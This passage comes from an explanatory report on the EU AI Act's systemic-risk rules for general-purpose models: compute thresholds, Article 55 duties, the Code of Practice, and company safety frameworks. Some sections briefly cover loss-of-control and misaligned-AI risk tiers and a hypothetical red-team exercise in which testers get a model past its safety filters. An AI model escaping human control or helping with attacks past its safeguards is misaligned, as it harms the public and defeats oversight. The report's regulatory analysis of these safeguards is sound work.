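If the Commission discovers a model with systemic risk that its provider has not notified, it may designate the model. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 has no matching procedure for a model that was classified under the compute presumption and later fell behind the most advanced models. This gap is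 strange because a rising standard affects those models most.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one or announced any designation. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that the AI Office sent providers of such models extra questions about Article 55 in August 2026, so the office must have at least a working list. Providers' duties follow from the classification itself and apply even without a published list. But without one, a company that builds on a model can't easily check whether the model's provider has these duties.

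### How many models exceed the threshold

The best public count, which runs to mid-2025, is by the research group Epoch AI. It identified 33 models estimated to have used at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and listed another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. The 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, and Mistral was the only developer from the EU.

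Epoch AI searched recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads for candidate models, then estimated the training compute of each. It could calculate the figure where a developer had published either the number of parameters and the amount of data, or the chips and the training time. For many other models, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. It used models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, then read off the compute that corresponded to the other model's scores.

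Epoch AI tested this second method on models with known compute, and its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI gave only nine of its 33 estimates its highest confidence rating and called ten speculative. The count of developers is probably more reliable than the count of models, since most large developers have at least one model that is clearly over the threshold.

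The count also differs from the number of models whose providers have duties today. Some of the 33 may never have reached the EU market, one was still in training, and providers of models released there before August 2025 still have extra time to comply. There is no comparable count of newer models.

Forecasts suggest that many models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 would do so by the end of 2028. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) considered a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 FLOP. It projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time, and assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below it much as in the past. Its median forecast was about 30 notable models above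 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, but the 2030 figure ranged from 61 to 528 depending on investment and on how many developers could keep up. In April 2026, the news article *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months. That July, the European Commission still described the stricter rules as relevant to "a limited number of providers". The number of providers can stay small even as the number of models grows, because a few companies release most of the largest models.

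### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The argument for a compute threshold has three premises: systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities (recital 111), models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and developers can estimate compute before training, whereas the full range of a model's capabilities may only become clear after release. If these premises are right, compute is a sensible way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Even then, compute does not necessarily measure danger, which is why the Act allows providers to contest the presumption.

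The practical premise is the strongest, because no benchmark can test a model that does not exist yet and a provider may choose which test results to publish. The premise about capabilities and risk is weaker. The Commission accepts that smaller models may pose systemic risks through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

Most of the debate is about whether compute still predicts capability. Epoch AI's curves are evidence that it roughly does, but fitting them required leaving out models less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family, because developers get more out of the same compute as their methods improve. Compute predicts capability fairly well among models of similar age, but badly between a model from 2023 and one from 2026. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency, distillation and reinforcement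 learning as developments that weaken the threshold.

A distilled model's total leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. A company could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and a twentieth of that to train a small one that inherits much of its ability, and the small model would be below the threshold. This gap may be partly closed when one company makes both models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as treating smaller variants of a general-purpose model as general-purpose too. But the post does not extend this interpretation to systemic risk, and the interpretation would hardly help when a competitor makes the distilled model.

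Another problem is that compute used to run a model doesn't count towards the threshold, since ordinary use is not training. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better with more steps. The 200-billion-parameter model above needs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much to write 100,000. Because extra steps can raise test scores, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its scores. It thought that the smaller o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25 FLOP. However, reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason does count towards the total, and the strongest reasoning models are mostly built on large models that are over the threshold anyway.

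As training gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold misses some capable models and captures some weaker ones. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026, and a model trained with that much compute would fall far below the threshold for the presumption. Cheaper chips also let more companies train models above 10^25 FLOP that are nowhere near the best. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute of the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set equal to the largest run would be about a hundredth of the largest run three years later.

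Whether it is worse for a fixed threshold to include too many models or too few depends on the purpose of the systemic-risk class. Article 3(64) implies that the class is meant to contain the most advanced models. These are all well above the threshold, so its main fault for that purpose is that it also includes less advanced ones. If the class is instead meant to contain every model that could help someone cause a disaster, the threshold increasingly misses dangerous models, and raising it would make this worse.

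### Correcting the threshold

The Act has two mechanisms for addressing these objections. One is designation, which covers individual models below the threshold, such as a distilled model that performs as well as the leading ones. But the Commission has to find the model first, and the provider will probably not have notified the Commission about it. The Commission must then gather evidence on the Annex XIII criteria, perhaps while the model is already in wide use. Designation is therefore better suited to a few unusual cases than to a general shift in how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

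Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that change the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission has considerable room to decide when a change is necessary. Recital 111 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold, without indicating whether it should go up or down.

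Most of the pressure so far has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law. In October, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies, including work on compute thresholds and on reach as a criterion for systemic risk (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025).

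Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would remove the presumption from most of the models on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of these, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26 FLOP. The models losing the presumption would include both of Mistral's, GPT-4, and most of the others that were at the frontier in 2023 and 2024. The Commission would have to designate any of them that it still considered dangerous.

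Bertuzzi found that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although experts and governments had urged it to. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act since then. If it adopted one now, the Parliament and the Council would normally have at least three months to object, so the threshold is likely to remain in force into 2027.

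## What Article 55 demands and how far the Code of Practice binds

Article 55(1) gives providers of models with systemic risk four additional duties, and the Code of Practice is the main guide to meeting them. The Act attaches several similar-sounding legal effects to codes, standards and commitments, which has led some commentators to overstate the Code's legal force.

### The four duties

Point (a), in the text consolidated by Osborne Clarke, requires a provider to evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also carry out and document adversarial testing. The purpose is to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so testing only the model's mathematical ability does not fulfil the duty. Many of the relevant dangers have no standardised test, and for those a provider can only follow the best current practice.

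Point (b), the broadest, requires the provider to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. Because the risks only have to be possible, a provider can't wait for evidence of harm. But the article doesn't set how far a risk must be reduced, so halving it and reducing it by 99% both count as mitigation.

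Point (c) requires the provider to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay and to national authorities where appropriate. In practice, the provider needs a system for recording incidents before any occur. Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which includes protection against both data centre break-ins and theft of the weights over a network.

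### The Act does not require a safety framework

Articles 51 to 56 do not contain the word "framework". The closest provision is Article 56(2)(d), under which the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must aim for a code of practice that covers the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks, including their documentation. The provision does not require providers to write anything.

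The Safety and Security Framework comes from Commitment 1 of the Code's safety chapter. Signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Of the chapter's ten commitments, Commitment 6 corresponds to the cybersecurity duty and Commitment 9 to the duty on incidents. The other eight mostly expand on the duties to evaluate models and to assess and mitigate risks.

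The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to manage that risk and, under Article 53(1)(a), to document their testing and evaluation results, but it does not require them to adopt a document called a safety and security framework. A framework is one way to show that a provider is managing its risks, and a large company with no written policy would struggle to convince the Commission that it was doing so properly. It is therefore roughly right to say that EU law makes the leading developers have safety frameworks.

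### Four legal effects

| Legal effect | Basis | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | Harmonised standard, Article 55(2) | The authorities assume that the provider complies unless they show otherwise | No standard exists for these duties |
| Reliance on a code | Code assessed as adequate, Article 55(2) | The provider can use its adherence as evidence of compliance | Available since August 2025 |
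| General validity | Implementing act, former Article 56(6) | The Commission could approve a code for the whole EU | Abolished in July 2026 |
| Binding commitments | Commission decision, Article 93 | An offer that a provider makes during enforcement becomes a legal obligation | Available since August 2026 |

Suppose the Commission suspects that a provider tested its model too lightly. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on evaluation, the Commission would have to show that the testing was still inadequate. If the provider had followed the Code instead, it could present its adherence as evidence, which the Commission would weigh along with everything else it knows. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

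Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the adopted text of the AI Omnibus, confirms that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, was therefore wrong to say that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity" and that regulators will assume that adherence demonstrates compliance. CSET also expected the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act. That was a reasonable guess in July 2025, but the Commission does not appear to have done so before it lost the power.

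Recital 41 also contains a slip that could confuse providers of models with systemic risk. It cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2) as the provisions that allow them to rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. Article 54(2) is about authorised representatives, so the legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2).

The Act never defined general validity. On one interpretation, it would have made a code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign the code. Some older guidance still mentions the power to grant it. For example, a European Commission FAQ on a separate code, about labelling AI-generated content, described the power in mid-July 2026, shortly before its abolition took effect.

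A provider could challenge the Commission's remaining power to impose common rules under Article 56(9). The article set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for finalising a code, and the provider could argue that the same deadline applied to finding a code inadequate. The Commission has the better argument, because it must keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives.

Binding commitments under Article 93 are different from the Code's ten numbered commitments. A company accepts the Code's commitments by signing it, but signing does not make them legal obligations. Under Article 93, a provider facing enforcement proceedings can offer measures to reduce a particular systemic risk, and the Commission can make those measures binding by formal decision.

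### What a signature changes

The European Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet the ones they already have. But signing affects how the Commission supervises a company. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that they benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take (European Commission, 2025).

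The AI Office also promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, because some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

One disadvantage of signing the Code is that the Commission can more easily notice when a company departs from it. Article 55 is so general that a company and the Commission could argue for months about whether a given level of testing was enough, while the Code is much more specific. Signing is probably still worthwhile for a company that intends to do most of what the Code asks anyway, because the company learns in advance what the Commission will look for.

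### How independent experts drafted the Code

The AI Office started the drafting process for the Code of Practice in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it as chairs and vice-chairs. More than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part. The experts worked through over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops, according to the European Commission. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants relied on plenary meetings and written comments. Unlike European standards bodies, the chairs did not need consensus, so they could keep a rule that many participants disliked.

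The drafts changed considerably:

| Version | Form |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft, December 2024 | 66 pages, with commitments, measures and key performance indicators |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Separate documents by subject, with 16 commitments on safety and security |
| Final version, 10 July 2025 | Three chapters, with 10 commitments on safety and security |

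In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they had refined the commitments and measures while keeping the Code's objectives. They limited the safety part to models with systemic risk, as does the final version. The final version came more than two months after the 2 May 2025 deadline in Article 56(9).

The chairs of the safety chapter wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. They said so publicly when the Commission published the Code, and urged the Commission to keep the group that small. Epoch AI's count of 12 developers in mid-2025 was within that range. If cheaper computing power brings dozens of smaller companies above the compute threshold, the chapter will apply to companies its drafters did not have in mind. The chapter lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports,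 but they would still have a great deal to do.

### Who has signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Twenty-six companies had signed in the summer of 2025, and the Commission does not explain the drop. Probably only a handful of the 21 have a model with systemic risk. The others are mostly smaller developers, for which the relevant chapters are those on transparency and copyright. Two large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not on the list.

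xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Article 56(7) allows a company without systemic-risk models to limit itself to the part of a code on the basic duties. It doesn't mention the reverse choice, which xAI made, but the Commission has accepted it. In effect, a company can treat the three chapters as three separate codes.

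Meta declined to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta had still not signed a year later.

The complaint about uncertainty is the weaker of the two. A company that signs the Code still gets no presumption of conformity, but one that refuses faces more uncertainty, because it has only the four general duties in Article 55 and no text that the Commission has already assessed as an adequate way to meet them.

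The European Commission answers the objection about scope by saying that the Code neither creates new duties nor extends existing ones. Kaplan has a point about the text, because Article 55 mentions neither a company-wide framework nor measurable tiers of risk. CSET, which welcomed the chapter, also described it as going "far beyond current industry practices". But a voluntary code can contain more than the law demands without changing the law. Meta's objection will look much stronger if the Commission accepts only measures that closely match the Code from companies that comply by other means, because the Code will then in practice set the standard for everyone.

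### What a non-signatory must show

Article 55(2), like the parallel rule in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a provider outside the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Its clumsy wording literally covers providers who do not adhere to a code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard, which would include every signatory because no such standard exists. The legislators must have meant providers who do neither.

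The European Commission expects a non-signatory to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The non-signatory may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. The AI Office reasons that it knows less about how such a company complies and will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model after its release.

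The gap analysis is only an example, so a company could justify its measures without mentioning the Code. That would be risky, because the officials reading its explanation will know the Code well and probably make the comparison themselves. CSET seems right to regard the Code as a useful signal of the depth and rigour that the Commission may expect from non-signatories too.

The Code's signatories recognise in a recital that a provider may achieve equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, and that such innovations should be considered for wider adoption. The recital doesn't bind the Commission, but a non-signatory could reasonably cite it to argue that its own measures should be judged by their results.

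### Standards and revisions

The Code is a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists, but the Commission does not appear to have requested one for the duties in Article 55. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added a duty to request standardisation work, but it concerns high-risk systems and the laws on products that contain them. The Code is therefore likely to remain the main guide to compliance for some time. Signatories may be able to use international standards that cover the same subjects as the safety chapter, but doing so would not give them a presumption of conformity.

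The AI Office has said it will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. The chairs had recommended regular reviews, along with emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases. The Commission has so far said only that it may propose a streamlined process. It does not appear to have published a revised Code by early December 2026. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the current version.

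A revision of the Code will not automatically apply to existing signatories. The European Commission plans to share any new text with them and invite them to sign it. A company could decline, and the Commission has not explained whether adherence to the old version would still count as evidence. It would presumably count for less if the Commission had revised the Code because the old measures were out of date.

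### Three cases

A signatory that confirms its framework only one week before releasing a model breaks its commitment under the Code, which asks for at least two weeks. But Article 55 sets no such deadline, and the Commission cannot fine a company merely for departing from a voluntary code. The company should expect questions and can no longer cite full adherence as evidence of compliance, but it has complied with the Act if it can show that it properly assessed and mitigated the model's risks before release. Releasing the model with no risk assessment at all would breach both the Code and Article 55(1)(b), and the Commission could fine the company for breaching the Act.

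A second company refuses to sign the Code but has its own safety policy, with dangerous-capability tests, limits on release and strong security. It can still comply fully with Article 55. It has to send the AI Office an account of its measures, and it chooses to include a gap analysis, which shows that its policy doesn't cover large-scale manipulation of people, one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The Code's list doesn't bind the company, but the Act requires it to assess all possible systemic risks. It must either explain convincingly why its model poses no such risk or add the missing assessment. A signatory with the same policy would also have to close this gap.

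A third company signs and then withdraws, which the Commission allows at any time. Its duties under Article 55 continue, but it now has to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. It could keep the same measures and present them as its own policy. Withdrawal would not excuse an earlier breach of the Act or cancel a request for information that the Commission had already sent. It also would not release the company from commitments it had offered and the Commission had made binding under Article 93, because that obligation comes from a Commission decision, not the company's signature.

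## The Safety and Security Framework

AI companies had been publishing safety policies for nearly two years when the Code appeared in July 2025. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy centred on "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the proposal for such policies to METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A company that adopts such a policy promises that if its model can do some dangerous thing, it will have certain protections in place before going further.

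In May 2024, at an international summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier AI safety policies, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

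Each company chose which risks its policy covered. Campos (2025), the founder of an organisation that rates these policies, complained in *The EU Code of Practice* that companies picked different practices and none was ahead on every point. Some policies left out persuasion, and some left out cyberattacks. Companies other than Meta almost never described the scenarios behind their thresholds, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a threshold was too high.

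The Code retains the conditional promise but makes it more uniform. Every signatory must cover the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It must set measurable thresholds for each risk and show its whole policy to a regulator. Campos thought the common list would most change how companies identify risks. He thought the rules on accepting risk mainly generalised what companies already did.

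### What a framework must contain

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a "high-level description" of how a company assesses and reduces systemic risks, including measures it only plans to take. In its free template for a hypothetical developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), METR interprets this requirement as covering Commitments 2 to 6, from identifying risks to protecting model weights.

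The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which the Code's glossary defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at the time, so a company can't satisfy the Code just by copying its competitors. METR does not consider its own template state-of-the-art.

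#### Trigger points for lighter tests

At a minimum, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it releases a model. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points that its framework must describe and justify. The signatory can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, or who has access to the model and with what tools. If a lighter test or an incident raises concern, the signatory must widen its assessment or repeat the full one.

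In METR's template, the developer tests the model each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles, after each phase of later training, before more teams get access, and before the model gets new tools. Suppose a training run uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the first test comes at 1.5 × 10^24. Leaving aside the adjustment, the developer tests again at 3 × 10^24, at 6 × 10^24 and at the end. Half of the run's compute is used between the last two tests, which is a long gap if a dangerous ability appears suddenly. A cautious developer would add a trigger based on time or benchmark scores, and METR's template includes a benchmark trigger.

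#### Forecasts and outside input

For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts produced with other companies. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate gives the AI Office some warning, and a year later the office can compare it with what happened.

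The framework must also describe whether and how outside actors, including governments, influence the company's decision to go ahead with a model. Results from independent evaluators do not count, because other parts of the Code cover them. The requirement is weak, since a company could meet it by truthfully stating that no outsider has influence.

### Deadlines and reassessment

| Step | Deadline |
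|---|---|
| Confirm the framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office unredacted access | Within five business days of confirmation |
| Give the AI Office access to an update | Within five business days of the update's confirmation |
| Reassess the framework | Every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if there are grounds for doubt |

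"Confirmed" means that the framework has received the approvals required by the company's own governance rules. A company must meet both parts of the first deadline. The developer in the earlier example, which notified the Commission on 15 March, must confirm its framework by 12 April, more than two weeks before its training run ends. A company that notifies the Commission on 1 June and plans to release its model on 22 June must confirm its framework by 8 June. A company that already has a framework mainly needs to make sure the framework covers the new model.

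The company must reassess the framework early if it has reason to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has become inadequate. Reasons could include a serious incident or a safeguard that attackers have learned to defeat. In the reassessment, the company checks whether its measures suit its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. It also records every departure from the framework since the last reassessment, with the reasons, and plans remedies where it may depart again. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the company changed the text.

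### When a risk counts as acceptable

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, each company sets its own risk acceptance criteria and justifies them in its framework. Neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies how much risk is acceptable.

The main criteria are systemic risk tiers. A company must define these tiers by a model's capabilities, and may also use the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise the company would have no defined point at which it needs further safeguards. The framework must outline the safeguards for each tier.

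A company must use tiers for the four risks on the common list. For any other systemic risk, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must then explain how it uses its criteria to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this keeps the risks acceptable. The overall judgement matters when a model is just below the limit on several risks at once.

The company must also apply a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. The company should act before its measurements reach the tier, because the measurements may be too low.

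Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must first withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the whole assessment. The measure makes no exception for a company whose competitors have gone ahead.

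A temporary safeguard satisfies the Code if it makes the risk acceptable, but a company may not continue while the risk remains too high, even if it has taken steps to reduce it. Campos therefore probably went too far in arguing that the stop rule would prevent companies from using short-term safeguards when long-term ones were not ready, which Anthropic's policy allowed in 2025.

### A cyberattack tier, from definition to decision

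METR's template of August 2025 has a tier for models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. METR sets the measurable threshold at solving, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Under the template, the developer must protect the weights against theft by most attackers before it develops such a model. Before releasing the model, it must check the identity of customers who want to use the advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that the template's safeguards may not be sufficient.

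Models have improved a lot since then, so suppose a company sets its tier at 40 hours, a working week. It assembles 40 challenges of about that length, and a model reaches the tier if it solves 20 of them.

The company then sets a safety margin of 20 percentage points. Ten of these reflect the fact that outside testers have typically got scores about ten points higher from its models than its own staff did. The other ten allow for improvements before the next full assessment. The company will therefore treat the tier as reached once a model solves 30% of the challenges, or 12 out of 40.

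The company's new model solves 14 of 40 challenges, or 35%. Without a margin, the company would have concluded that the model was below the tier. Chance is another reason for caution, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would solve 14 or fewer about one time in 25. The company treats the tier as reached and applies the safeguards: stronger security, identity checks and filters that block requests for help with attacks.

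The company's acceptance criterion for this tier is that professional testers, given two weeks, cannot get the model to help with a complete attack with its safeguards in place. The testers succeed on the third day, so the company has to judge the risk unacceptable and can't release the model as planned. It improves the filters, repeats the assessment from the beginning and brings in a second team, which fails to get the model to help with a complete attack. The company then judges this risk acceptable and, if it also accepts the other risks, releases the model.

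The company also needs a higher tier that the model has not reached, and sets one at 160 hours, about a working month. Suppose the length of the challenges its models can solve has been doubling every four to six months. Going from 40 to 160 hours takes two doublings, so the company forecasts in its framework that its models will reach the next tier in eight to twelve months. It must also state that the forecast assumes the trend will continue.

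### Responsibility within the company

Commitment 8 requires a company to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level. Its main purpose is to separate the people who take risks from those who check them. The Code presumes that a company meets the requirement on responsibilities if it follows this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks:

| Responsibility | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
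| Managing the risks | Executives in charge of the work that creates them, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring risk management | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance that the measures are adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit function and outside help as appropriate |

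Smaller companies can simplify this, for example by giving oversight to one board member. All signatories must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. They must also promote a "healthy risk culture". Samwald and colleagues suggest two indicators of this: staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company does not retaliate against anyone who informs the authorities about systemic risks.

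OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. It also presents major updates of its public framework to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. How much the Irish board's oversight matters depends on whether it can stop a release that managers elsewhere want.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve regular risk reports and make the resulting decisions on models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must give explicit approval if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. This check is useful because a company under competitive pressure would most want to use that argument.

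### What the public sees

Signatories give the AI Office their full framework but publish at most a summary. Under Measure 10.2, they publish this summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Signatories need not publish a summary if all their models are similarly safe to, or safer than, models that meet the Code's criteria for safe reference models.

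California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks since January 2026. It therefore gives American companies a clearer reason to publish than the Code does.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, is both the framework required by SB 53 and the public summary of the company's framework under the Code. OpenAI still treats its older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also has a compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It keeps this separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary.

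A document for both jurisdictions must meet the broader rule on each point. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU definition has no such minimum and also covers harm to fundamental rights, so a company that considered only incidents of that size would miss some of the risks it must assess in the EU.

### How current frameworks compare

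The table shows which of the four compulsory risks have tiers or thresholds in the public documents of the companies that have published the most. For Anthropic's compliance framework, it shows the risks the company listed in its announcement of the framework.

| Risk | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anthropic's voluntary policy, July 2026 | Anthropic's compliance framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
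| CBRN | Three tiers | Yes | Chemical and biological only | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | Yes | No | Listed |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | Yes, through levels for AI research and misalignment | Yes, through thresholds for misaligned AI and automated research | Listed |

Manipulation is the clearest gap. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release addresses this risk better than testing it beforehand, and describes its approach as still at an early stage. It may be right that monitoring works better, since a model's effect on an election is hard to measure in a laboratory. But the Code allows alternatives to tiers only for risks outside the common list, and manipulation is on that list. OpenAI also states that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other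 three risks, so the gap is probably not just an omission from the summary.

Other omissions from OpenAI's summary are weaker evidence, because the full version may include what is missing. The summary does not forecast when models will reach the next tier or match safeguards to individual tiers. OpenAI is also vague about what triggers lighter tests, writing that it "may from time to time" conduct them. It is more specific about the safety margin. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

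Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers all four risks and comes closest to the Code's structure. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, and alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches those levels. The April 2026 update added lower "tracked" levels for some risks. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate response to significant risks before they become critical. However, Google may decide on specific safeguards only once a model reaches a level, while the Code requires at least an outline in advance.

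Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold and would not satisfy the Code on its own. Anthropic does not claim that it would, and uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) covers the measures on identifying risks, *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) covers safeguards, and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers decisions and responsibilities. The method is good for finding missing promises, but it can't show whether companies keep the promises they make. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions of their policies that the institute used.

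The institute used xAI's Risk Management Framework dated 20 August 2025. Campos thought xAI had no stop rule, but he was not certain, and his talk appeared the day before that version of the framework. xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, so it has committed to Measure 4.2 regardless of what its older policy contained.

The European Commission lists Mistral AI as a full signatory, but Mistral was not among the twelve companies that METR identified as having published policies, and it does not appear to have published a summary since. It may still have a framework. If it has released a model with systemic risk since August 2025, the AI Office should have the full text, and Mistral could argue that a public summary was unnecessary. Outsiders cannot check whether the office has the text or whether a summary was necessary.

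### Whether companies can loosen their own thresholds

The company in the cyberattack example itself chose the 40 hours, the 50% and the safety margin. It could choose less strict numbers when a product is ready before its safeguards.

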